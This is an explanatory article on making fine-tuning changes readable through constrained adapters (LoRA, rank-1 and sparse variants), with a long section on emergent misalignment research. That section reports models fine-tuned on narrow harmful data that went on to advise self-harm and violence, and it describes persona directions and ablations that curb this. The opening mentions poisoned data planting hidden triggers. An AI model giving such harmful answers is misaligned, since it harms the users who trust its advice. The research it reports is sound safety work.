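# Making fine-tuning weight changes interpretable by constraining adapter structure

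## What fine-tuning changes and why adapter parts are hard to read

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn a general language model, trained to predict all kinds of text, into one that follows instructions, works through mathematics problems or declines dangerous requests. It can also teach unwanted behaviour, such as a hidden trigger planted by poisoned training examples. In principle, an engineer who suspects this could find the evidence by comparing the numbers inside the original model (the base model) with those in the fine-tuned one. But the difference can consist of billions of small, unlabelled adjustments, which nobody can read. One response is to restrict the change in advance. The engineer trains a small added module, called an adapter, whose structure allows only a limited kind of change,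 and then studies its parts.

### From weight matrices to low-rank adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors are called activations, and each layer of the model multiplies them by weight matrices. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns takes a vector x of k numbers and returns Wx, a vector of d numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The entries of the matrix are the weights, and training adjusts them.

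Full fine-tuning can change every weight. It turns a weight matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is a dense update with as many entries as W₀ and no imposed structure. Each entry connects one input coordinate to one output coordinate, and neither coordinate need represent anything a person would recognise. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, describe the parameters behind new reasoning behaviour in a fine-tuned model as many, and the differences as diffuse. Researchers can still compare the internals of the original and fine-tuned models, a practice called model diffing, but an adapter could give them far less to compare.

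The best-known adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves W₀ untouched and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is the number of independent directions the change can use, and it is far smaller than d or k. The user picks the constant α, which sets the size of the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training starts from the unchanged base model. After training, an engineer can add the update to W₀ and run the result as an ordinary model, with no loss of speed.

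Hu and colleagues designed their adapters to save memory and storage, not to make weight changes readable. They trained rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix (the matrices that govern how tokens exchange information), which cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The saving comes from storing fewer numbers for each matrix. A full update to a d × k matrix has dk numbers, while a rank-r adapter has (d + k)r. The table gives both counts for two square matrices, one with a width of 4,096 and one with GPT-3's width of 12,288. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) uses the smaller width for a model with 7 billion parameters.

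| Update to one matrix | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 24,576 |
| Rank 16 | 131,072 | 393,216 |
| Full | 16,777,216 | 150,994,944 |

But a model has many matrices, so the total number of adapter parameters can be large. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) trained rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The adapters had 17.9 million trainable parameters, which is 0.193 per cent of the model but still too many to read one at a time.

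What the product form does offer is a different way of reading. An input x first meets A, which turns it into r numbers, z = Ax. These are the adapter latents. Each latent measures how well the input matches one row of A, the latent's read direction. B then multiplies each latent by one of its own columns, the latent's write direction, and adds up the results. Apart from the constant α/r, the adapter's output is therefore

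z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + … + zᵣbᵣ

Described this way, a rank-16 adapter looks like sixteen rules of the form "to the extent that the input contains this pattern, add that vector". Anyone who could put each pattern and effect into plain words could explain what fine-tuning did to that matrix.

### Why the latents of an ordinary LoRA are arbitrary

Unfortunately the sixteen rules are not unique. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, set out the argument in a few lines. Take any r-by-r matrix M that has an inverse. Since M⁻¹M is the identity matrix, which changes nothing,

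BA = B(M⁻¹M)A = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

An adapter with factors BM⁻¹ and MA computes the same function as one with factors B and A, but its latents are MAx instead of Ax.

For example, let A and B both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, leave out the constant, and take the input x = (1, 2). The latents and the output are then both (1, 2). Now let M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which replaces the first latent with the sum of the two, so the latents become (3, 2). The new output factor is the inverse of M, [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. It subtracts the second latent from the first and leaves the second unchanged, so the output is still (1, 2).

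Suppose the first input coordinate measured how French a text is and the second how much it resembles computer code. Someone interpreting the original adapter would label the first latent "French". In the rewritten adapter, the first latent is just as active on pure code as on pure French, so an accurate label would be "French or code". No test of the model's behaviour could show which label is right, because both adapters behave identically. The latents are not identifiable, meaning that the learned function does not determine them. Training starts A from random values, so the particular A and B it produces may depend as much on those values as on the data.

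Putterman and colleagues encountered the same problem when they built networks that take a LoRA adapter's weights as input and predict, for example, its training data. They wanted quantities that don't change with M. The singular values of BA, which measure the strength of the update along its main axes, meet this requirement but discard too much information. Flipping the sign of one factor reverses the update, which can wreck the fine-tuned model, yet leaves every singular value unchanged. Multiplying out BA loses nothing, but the resulting matrix again has dk entries, which is too many to read.

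A rank-1 adapter avoids most of this ambiguity. It has a single latent, so M is just a nonzero number c, and the only possible rewriting multiplies A by c and divides B by c. If c is −2, a latent value of 3 becomes −6, and the write vector halves in length and reverses direction. The latent's scale and sign are therefore still arbitrary, but the function determines which inputs move the latent furthest from zero and the line along which it writes.

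Masiak and colleagues stress that a direction can be identifiable without being interpretable. They argue that a single direction that must produce the whole effect of fine-tuning is bound to respond to a mixture of things. This argument is strongest when the adapter is on one matrix. Ward and colleagues attached a rank-1 adapter to each of 448 matrices, which spread the effect across 448 latents. Even so, they found that these latents had single, clean meanings only about as often as the model's own neurons did.

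### Five things an adapter can restrict

Low rank limits the total number of directions the change can use, and every token passes through the same r directions. Other designs restrict other properties, which affects what an interpreter might find.

Activation sparsity limits how many latents act on any one token. In Masiak and colleagues' adapter, TopKLoRA, the latents pass through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and then only the k largest are kept. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, the adapter has 64 latents per matrix, and each token uses at most 8 of them. This selection also removes most of the arbitrariness. In the earlier example, if only the largest latent is kept, the original latents (1, 2) become (0, 2) and the output is (0, 2), while the rewritten latents (3, 2) become (3, 0) and the output is (3, 0). The two versions no longer compute the same function, so the training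 data can favour one over the other. Only the order of the latents and a single positive scale factor common to all of them remain arbitrary.

Weight sparsity limits how many entries of the matrix change, so the update is a full-sized matrix made up mostly of zeros. Retault and Berreby (2025), in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, train such updates, pruned until 3.46 per cent of the trainable parameters remain, and note that their method does not cap the rank. An update that changes few weights can still act along many directions. An identity matrix of width 4,096 has full rank, though only 4,096 of its nearly 17 million entries are nonzero. A matrix of all ones, by contrast, changes every weight but has rank 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning changes a fairly small set of a model's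 weights, but the average update has more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank.

Gates restrict when a direction is used. *GLoRIA* (Mehralian, Farasyn and colleagues, 2026) adapts a Dutch speech recogniser to regional dialects. Its update is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, each multiplied by a non-negative gate that a small network computes from the recording's latitude and longitude. A piece can therefore be strong in West Flanders and nearly absent in Limburg. A penalty on the gates' entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, pushes each location towards using only a few pieces. The gates stay the same throughout a recording, whereas TopKLoRA selects its latents again at every token.

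Mehralian and colleagues also penalise read directions that are not perpendicular to one another or not of unit length, and do the same for write directions, so that the pieces stay distinct. This orthogonality penalty would not make the latents identifiable on its own, because a set of perpendicular directions stays perpendicular when rotated. If M in the running example is a clockwise rotation by 45 degrees, the latents go from (1, 2) to roughly (2.1, 0.7), but the penalty is still zero and the output is still (1, 2). The gates do more to make the pieces identifiable, because if each piece has its own multiplier and the multipliers vary independently from place to place, a rewriting that mixes the pieces will generally change the function.

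### Describing the parts and testing what they do

Once an adapter has well-defined latents, researchers still have to find out what they respond to. Ideally, each latent is monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single describable thing. Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts, which is the main reason researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

An SAE is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), which turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths. Its decoder computes x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec, an approximation of x. Training balances the accuracy of this approximation against the number of active features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives typical dictionary sizes of 16,384 to 262,144 features, with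 fewer than 1 per cent of them active on a given input. The encoder and decoder resemble an adapter's read and write directions, but an adapter alters the model's activations instead of copying them. Because an adapter is trained only for its effect on the model's output, Masiak and colleagues expect adapter latents to cause behaviour more reliably than SAE features do.

SAE features also have an identifiability problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs of the same design trained on different amounts of data by matching their features one to one. In one configuration on Gemma-2-2B, only 29 per cent of the features learned from 50 million tokens had a close match among those learned from 500 million, although the SAE trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well. An SAE is therefore a useful comparison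 for an adapter, but its features are unlikely to be the true list of a model's concepts.

Because there are thousands of latents or features to label, researchers use another language model to label them. In a typical procedure, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that most activated each latent, marked the activation strength at each token, and asked GPT-5-mini for an explanation of at most ten words. The same model then graded the latent 0 if it was specific and clear, 1 if it was broad or noisy but consistent with every example, and 2 if it was apparently polysemantic. Ghosh and colleagues use a stricter check, testing whether the description predicts activation on text that wasn't used to write it. Kim and colleagues object that language models both write and grade the explanations, with no correct answer to compare against. Ward and colleagues suspect that such descriptions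 often miss a feature's true role. A label based on activating passages also describes only the read direction, not what the write direction does to the model's answers.

Researchers test what a component does by ablation: they switch it off and see what behaviour is lost. A set of components that together produce a behaviour is called a circuit. It is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping only it preserves the behaviour. Masiak and colleagues apply strict versions of both tests to adapters. A set of latents counts as necessary only if setting it to zero eliminates the behaviour on every prompt in the test set. It counts as sufficient only if, with every other latent set to zero, it produces the behaviour about as often as the whole adapter does (within two standard errors).

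Adapters suit this kind of test unusually well because setting all their latents to zero leaves the base model, which works on its own. For an ordinary neuron, zero is not a comparable baseline. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked out 12 neurons in a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27 per cent, but replacing them with their values from other capital questions barely changed it. The answer depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

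The result of ablating individual latents in an ordinary LoRA depends on the arbitrary choice of M. The original and rewritten adapters in the worked example behave identically when intact, but their outputs differ once the first latent is zeroed. The original adapter then outputs (0, 2). In the rewritten adapter, zeroing the first latent turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), which the output factor maps to (−2, 2).

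Passing a test of necessity also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Removing any large part of a network does damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and make-up. Their circuits of large components beat this control on most tasks. Yet under one of their two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, so those components mattered to the model in general. Tests of sufficiency have a similar weakness, because more than one set of parts may be able to produce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several circuits that each reproduce a small network's behaviour without error, and in many of Yavuz's test cases on larger models, two non-overlapping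 groups of neurons could each change the answer.

### Two questions for every adapter

Anyone who claims to have made fine-tuning readable with an adapter needs to establish whether the adapter's parts are both understandable and causal, and whether an unconstrained fine-tune would have learned the same thing.

The parts of an adapter need to be both interpretable and shown to have a causal role, and so far researchers have tended to do only one of these well. Masiak and colleagues carefully test the causal role of their latents but do not try to interpret them individually. Ward and colleagues describe their directions at length, but their attempts to steer the model along them were inconclusive.

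It is harder to tell whether the restriction changes what the model learns, because a readable adapter is direct evidence only about itself. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the weight changes a task needs have a low "intrinsic rank", and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3. But models with equal scores may work differently. The nearly full-rank updates from reinforcement learning also seem to count against the conjecture, though they don't refute it, because rank counts even the weakest directions and a few strong ones might still account for most of the effect. Another concern is that the adapter might create the effect being studied. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) makes this claim about subliminal learning, in which one model appears to pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. Earlier researchers had tested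 for this in open-weight models with rank-8 adapters.

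## Rank-one adapters and learned reasoning

A rank-1 adapter is the smallest change LoRA allows, so it is a natural place to start looking for an interpretable fine-tune. Ward and colleagues used one to study the training that produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps, often with doubts and corrections, before they answer.

Their base model was Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The training data, s1K-1.1, contained 1,000 reasoning problems with reasoning and answers written by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and totaled roughly 10 million tokens. Over five passes through the data, the adapter learned to imitate R1's written reasoning by predicting each next token. The training did not directly reward correct answers.

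The adapter covers seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers. Four are in attention (query, key, value and output), and three (gate, up and down) are in the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In total, the adapter covers 256 attention matrices and 192 MLP matrices. It has fewer than ten million trainable parameters, less than 0.03 per cent of the base model's parameter count.

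### How much of the gain the adapter recovers

Ward and colleagues compared the adapter with full fine-tuning on three benchmarks: AIME'24 (competition mathematics problems, in a version without figures), MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems), and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Benchmark | Questions | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
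| AIME'24 | 30 | 0.233 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.834 | 0.910 | 0.922 | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 0.490 | 0.581 | 0.591 | 90% |

Recovery is the adapter's improvement over the base model divided by full fine-tuning's improvement. For AIME'24 that is (0.500 − 0.233) / (0.600 − 0.233), or about 73 per cent. This measure is stricter than dividing the adapter's score by the fully fine-tuned model's score, since on MATH500 the base model already reaches 90 per cent of the fully fine-tuned score without any reasoning training.

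The percentages look more precise than they are. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, of which the base model solved 7, the adapter 15 and full fine-tuning 18. The adapter therefore gained 8 problems where full fine-tuning gained 11, which gives the 73 per cent. One more or one fewer correct answer from the adapter would move that figure by nine points. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem would score 12 or lower, or 18 or higher, more than a third of the time, so the gap between the adapter and full fine-tuning could easily be due to chance. The GPQA-Diamond figure also rests on few questions, with the adapter gaining 18 where full fine-tuning gained 20. MATH500 gives the steadiest estimate, with gains of 38 and 44. The range of 73 to 90 per cent thus comes from three separate estimates, each based on a single score per model. It supports the claim that the adapter recovers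 most of the gain, but not much more.

The rank-one adapter recovers most of the gain that one model gets from training on a thousand examples. Ward and colleagues point out that models trained on larger datasets probably contain circuits that theirs lacks. Commercial reasoning models get far more training, and it is not known how much of their ability would fit in such a small adapter.

### The adapter as a measuring device

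Each adapted matrix has only one latent, so it produces one number per token, or 448 per token across the whole model.

Those 448 latents are a complete record of what the adapter did at that token, because the write directions are fixed after training and anyone who has both can reconstruct every vector the adapter added. Full fine-tuning leaves no such short record, because the dense update to each matrix adds a vector with thousands of entries that can point in almost any direction. Ward and colleagues therefore propose using the adapter as a measuring device, by running text through the model, recording the latents at each token, and looking for what makes them rise and fall.

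Latent values need careful interpretation, partly because a latent in layer 50 receives activations that the adapter has already altered in the 49 layers below. Its value therefore mixes the base model's computation with the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers. Each latent is also a plain projection with no threshold, so its value is almost never exactly zero, and a negative value adds the opposite vector. A label based on a latent's strongest activations leaves out the smaller vectors it adds on ordinary tokens. For one latent, which responds to the numbering of positions in molecules, Ward and colleagues applied a threshold to the display to make its strongest activations easier to see.

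### What the latents respond to

To test whether the latents were readable, Ward and colleagues compared them with the first 60 neurons in each MLP of the unadapted model. They had GPT-5-mini label and grade both groups in the same way. About 22 per cent of the latents, or roughly 100 of the 448, were graded as cleanly monosemantic, and the neurons did about as well. Ward and colleagues consider this a good result because other researchers have recently found individual neurons useful for practical interpretability work. It is still modest, because SAEs were meant to improve on neurons.

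The two groups differed more in subject matter. The latents were more likely than the neurons to respond to answers and solutions, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. Both groups were tested on the same text, so its mathematical content cannot explain the difference. One latent consistently activates on the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, and another on single-letter variables and exponents. Both examples were hand-picked, as the paper acknowledges.

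All the labels come from language models. Claude Opus 4.1 created the categories and GPT-5-mini sorted the units into them. Ward and colleagues describe this process as subjective and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Labels written from a unit's strongest activations also tend to make the unit look more interpretable than it is. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, using the features of a different adapter, one trained to imitate a finished reasoning model. A language model using the labels to identify activating text scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the passages with the strongest activations, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on a uniform sample of all activating passages, compared with 0.50 for chance.

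Ward and colleagues took the passages from the adapter's own training set, which has only 1,000 problems. The top passages for a narrow topic may therefore come from a handful of documents, and a label can describe those documents accurately without predicting how the latent would behave on new text.

### Why the adapter needed a second dictionary

Ward and colleagues trained an adapter whose parts were meant to be readable, then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on those parts. The SAE took all 448 latents at each token as input, so a single feature could combine latents from any layer. Its dictionary had eight times as many features as there were latents, and about 2,000 remained after the researchers discarded those that never activated. They used a batch-top-k SAE, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, here an average of 16 per token.

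GPT-5-mini graded 62 per cent of these features as cleanly monosemantic and another 22 per cent as broad but consistent. One feature responds to hesitation markers such as "Hmm", another to "is" where it states an equality in a mathematical definition, a third to the formula for the volume of a sphere, and a fourth to "closed" in topology. Weighted by how strongly they activate, the features are mostly about mathematical operators and syntax, numbers, formatting and control of the reasoning process.

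If these features are real, the adapter uses its latents much as the model uses its neurons. It stores more patterns than it has latents by giving each pattern its own combination of latents, which works as long as few patterns occur at once. "Hmm" would then correspond to particular latents being high and others low, so reading the latents one by one would miss it. Constraining the adapter to rank 1 made the latents identifiable, but it evidently did not make each one correspond to a single idea.

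The restriction still made the second step easier. An SAE trained on an ordinary model has to cover everything the model represents, most of which is unrelated to the fine-tune. This SAE had only 448 inputs across all 64 layers, all added by the fine-tune. The drawback is that its features are again trained for reconstruction, which Masiak and colleagues built their sparse adapter partly to avoid.

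It is harder to say whether 62 per cent is high. SAE features are inactive on most tokens, which by itself makes them easier to describe than the latents, which are almost always active. Ward and colleagues compared the latents with neurons but gave no baseline for the SAE. Two other studies show why one is necessary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models, although the random models' features tended to respond to single tokens, while those from the trained models' later layers were more abstract. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead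 of the language model. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of targeted edits to the model.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, the batch-top-k design found only 3 of them, even though it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data. A closely related design, which fixes the number of active features for each token, found nearly all of them. The artificial task was harder than Ward and colleagues' in one respect, with 32 features per input dimension instead of 8, so the failure may not carry over. Still, the failure means that good reconstruction and readable labels are weak evidence that an SAE has found the patterns the adapter uses.

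A useful control, which would take fairly little work, would be to replace the 448 trained read directions with random ones, record the readings on the same text, train the same SAE on them and have the same model grade the features. Random directions would still pick up plenty of information, because the base model's activations contain a lot of it. If 60 per cent of those features also looked monosemantic, the original result would be weak evidence about fine-tuning. The result would be much more impressive if only 20 per cent did.

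### Switching parts of the adapter off

Ward and colleagues tested how the latents affect the model's output by setting them to zero, first individually and then a layer at a time. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the intact adapted model using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Later layers mattered much more than early ones, with the largest effects at layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. MLP latents mattered more than attention latents, and those on the gate matrices had the strongest average effect. This makes some sense because the gate matrix controls how much each MLP neuron contributes, and one write vector there can turn many neurons up or down together.

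They then removed all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters at once and ran the benchmarks again. The table shows their scores converted into numbers of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Base model | Whole adapter | Attention part removed | MLP part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (of 30) | 7 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| MATH500 (of 500) | 417 | 455 | 450 | 422 |
| GPQA-Diamond (of 198) | 97 | 115 | 102 | 100 |

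Ward and colleagues conclude that the MLP adapters drive most of the change. This is clearly right on MATH500, where the model keeps 87 per cent of the adapter's gain without the attention part and 13 per cent without the MLP part. On GPQA-Diamond, however, removing either part eliminates most of the gain, and the two results differ by only two questions. The two losses add up to 28 questions, though the whole adapter had gained only 18, so the parts must depend on each other. This is expected, because the latents were trained together and each read activations that the others had changed. On AIME'24, the model does worse with the attention part alone than with no adapter, but the difference is three problems, which is too small to support a conclusion.

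These ablations show that the adapter's parts have effects, but not that the labels describe those effects. For single latents, Ward and colleagues measured only the overall shift in probabilities, so it remains unknown whether switching off the "Wait" latent makes the model write "Wait" less often. The SAE features are even harder to test. Each one corresponds to a specific weighted set of write vectors spread across the layers, but its strength depends on all 448 latents, including those in the final layer, which runs after the earlier latents have already acted. Removing a feature would therefore take a second pass through the model, in which changes to the early layers would alter the later latent values.

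Steering experiments could have supplied the missing evidence. In these experiments, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it writes and check whether the expected behaviour appears. Ward and colleagues tried this with the adapter's directions and call the results inconclusive. They saw no effect until they steered at more than 50 times a latent's normal activation, and at that strength the model became prone to backtracking, producing words such as "Wait". One possible explanation is that the effect of fine-tuning is spread so thinly over the 448 latents that no single one has much effect alone. Another is that a model trained on R1's reasoning backtracks in response to a large disturbance of its activations in any direction. Ward and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

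### Why similar scores do not imply similar mechanisms

The adapter can stand in for a fully fine-tuned reasoning model only if the two work in roughly the same way. The evidence that they do is their similar benchmark scores.

That is weak evidence, because the adapter got 115 questions right on GPQA-Diamond and the full fine-tune 117, but we can't tell from the totals whether they were mostly the same questions. A deeper reason for doubt is that reasoning appears so easily. Hu, Ward and colleagues list several other small interventions that have drawn reasoning out of models not trained for it: changing only a constant vector in each layer, changing only certain modules, or adding steering vectors at selected moments. A constant vector is the same for every input, while a rank-1 adapter scales its vector according to the input, so these can't all be the same mechanism. Hu, Ward and colleagues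 also cite evidence that base models already show some of the self-reflection typical of reasoning models.

The simplest explanation is that Qwen could already do most of the reasoning and needed only a small change to start doing it. Many different changes might then work about equally well. The adapter would reveal one that fits into 448 latents, while full fine-tuning might have found another, or several at once, along with changes to the model's knowledge that a rank-1 adapter lacked the capacity for. Ward and colleagues write that reasoning performance "can arise" largely from minimal changes, and their scores support this for this model and these benchmarks. The scores don't establish that it does arise that way when every weight is free to change.

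It can also be tested. Both models start from the same base, so one could run them on the same text and compare how each shifts the base model's activations at each layer. One could also remove the adapter's write directions from the fully fine-tuned model's activations and see whether this harms its reasoning more than removing random directions does.

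## Rank-one adapters and emergent misalignment

Ward and colleagues spread the effect of fine-tuning over 448 latents and learned little from steering along individual write directions. Emergent misalignment is a simpler case, because one rank-1 adapter on one matrix can produce it. It is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money.

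*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour, both the prompts and the harmful content must fall outside the training domain, and the change must not just be a loss of ability. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice qualifies if it starts recommending crime, but not if it only gives more bad medical advice.

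### The smallest change that produces it

Experts surveyed by Betley and colleagues before publication had not expected the result. It gave researchers a specific behaviour to trace inside a model, but the best open-weight example, Qwen-Coder-32B trained on insecure code, was awkward to study because it gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones 33 per cent.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, aimed to build better model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait so that researchers can test methods on them. They fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on ordinary user requests paired with harmful answers about medicine, extreme sports or personal finance. Every model became misaligned on every dataset, though Gemma models were harder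 to misalign. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 per cent of the time and incoherent ones less than 1 per cent of the time. Full fine-tuning also produced misalignment, so the effect isn't a by-product of using adapters.

These rates come from eight open-ended questions. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues and colleagues object that such rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. They tested eight models on 13 datasets and found that fine-tunes with nearly the same rate on the original questions could show very different harmful behaviours. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing one model before and after an intervention than for ranking different models.

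Most of these organisms had far more adapter than anyone could read. Turner and colleagues wanted the smallest change that would still work, so they tried a single rank-1 adapter in layer 24 of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. They put it on the down-projection, the last matrix in the MLP. Each layer of a model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which all later layers read, and the down-projection writes directly to it. If h is the residual stream at some token, the adapter changes it to

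h + sb

where b is the write direction and s is the adapter latent multiplied by the scaling constant. The whole fine-tune consists of 18,944 numbers, compared with about 71 million for a dense update to the same matrix.

With a higher learning rate and a larger scaling constant than usual, this adapter produced misaligned answers 9.5 per cent of the time when trained on the sports data, 16 per cent on the medical data and 21.5 per cent on the financial data. More than 99.5 per cent of answers remained coherent. The financial figure may be somewhat inflated, because several of the eight questions invite answers about money (one is about how to make a quick buck), and harmful financial advice is within this model's training domain. This can't explain the whole effect, since 90 per cent of the misaligned answers in the larger sports fine-tune had nothing to do with sport.

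The experiment shows that a single direction can be enough to change a model's behaviour broadly. This inference is unusually secure because every other weight stayed frozen. But the direction's effect depends on the rest of the model. The adapter adds the same vector, varying only its size and sign, whether the resulting answer is sexist, reckless or criminal, so the 24 layers after it must already be able to turn that vector into an answer that fits the question.

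### A direction that several fine-tunes share

The write direction is one candidate for what misalignment looks like inside the model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found another by looking at activations instead of adapter weights. They took a medical fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B and collected misaligned and aligned answers. At each layer they averaged the residual stream over all the answer tokens in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

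v = (average over misaligned answers) − (average over aligned answers)

Each layer has a persona direction, an activation direction that separates a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. The name does not imply that the model has acquired a personality. Adding the direction at a single layer of the original chat model caused up to half of its answers to be misaligned, with the strongest effects in the middle layers.

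Soligo and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They rescaled v to length 1 and subtracted from each activation its component along v:

h − (h · v)v

For this ablation, they took a direction from a medical fine-tune with nine rank-1 adapters, each on the down-projection of a different layer. They then removed that direction from a much larger fine-tune, trained on the sports data with rank-32 adapters on 336 matrices. The first three rows of the table show their results. The other two rows are from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, in which Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Olmo-3.1-32B, a model from a different family.

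| Fine-tune | Direction removed | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical, 9 adapters | Each layer's own | 11.25% | 0% |
| Qwen, medical, 9 adapters | One direction throughout | 11.25% | 1% |
| Qwen, sports, 336 adapters | One from the 9-adapter medical model | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Olmo, medical | Its own | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Olmo, medical | One from an insecure-code model | 4.48% | 15.28% |

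In the most striking Qwen result (third row), a direction from a fine-tune with nine latents removed more than three quarters of the misalignment in a model fine-tuned on different data with over a thousand times as many latents. The small adapter had apparently learned something that the large one also used.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found similar agreement between fine-tuned versions in their attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three kinds of advice, using rank-32 adapters, and ranked the heads in each version by how far they moved activations towards that version's persona direction. All three versions shared three of their top five heads. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the base model cut misalignment from 50.7 to 12.5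 per cent in the financial version and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports version. In the medical version it fell less, from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent, and replacing random heads from the same layers reduced it to 33.5 per cent. All these rates come from only nine prompts.

But the agreement has limits. In the last row of the table, removing the insecure-code direction from Olmo's medical fine-tune more than tripled its misalignment. Li and colleagues found that the persona directions of Olmo's medical and financial fine-tunes had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. The three datasets of Turner and colleagues all consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers, so the shared direction may reflect harmful advice more than misalignment in general. The format of the data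 also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice data as code, or code data as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5 per cent.

### The adapter writes in a different direction

Soligo and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only 0.04 between the write direction of the single adapter at layer 24 and the persona direction at the same layer. One would expect a much higher similarity if the persona direction is how the model represents misalignment. Two random directions in this model's 5,120-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.014, positive or negative, so the overlap is probably real but very small.

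The adapter's write vector has an overlap of only 0.04 with the persona direction, so removing that direction changes the vector by only 4 per cent of its length. When Soligo and colleagues made this edit, misalignment still fell by 30 per cent. Removing the persona direction from the whole residual stream at layer 24 reduced misalignment by 76 per cent, and removing it at every layer reduced misalignment by 98 per cent.

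The gap between 30 and 76 per cent affects how to read the ablation table. This model has no adapters before layer 24, so anything along the persona direction at that point that the adapter did not add came from the frozen weights as they processed the text. Ablating the direction therefore interferes with the base model's own computation as well as undoing the fine-tune. The ablation shows that misaligned answers depend on the persona direction, but it overstates how much of the learned change lies along it.

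Two nearly perpendicular directions can both cause misalignment, so a direction that suffices to produce a behaviour need not be the only one that does. Each direction may contain a small component that causes misalignment and a large irrelevant one, or the later, nonlinear layers may convert both directions into much the same change. Soligo and colleagues found some support for both explanations. For the second, they steered the base model with each direction separately and compared the resulting changes further downstream. These had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above that for random vectors.

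### Nine adapters, two of them medical

With nine latents instead of one, Soligo and colleagues could ask whether training had given the latents different functions. The training data contained only medical questions, yet the misalignment spread to other topics, so perhaps the read directions had not learned to limit the bad advice to medicine.
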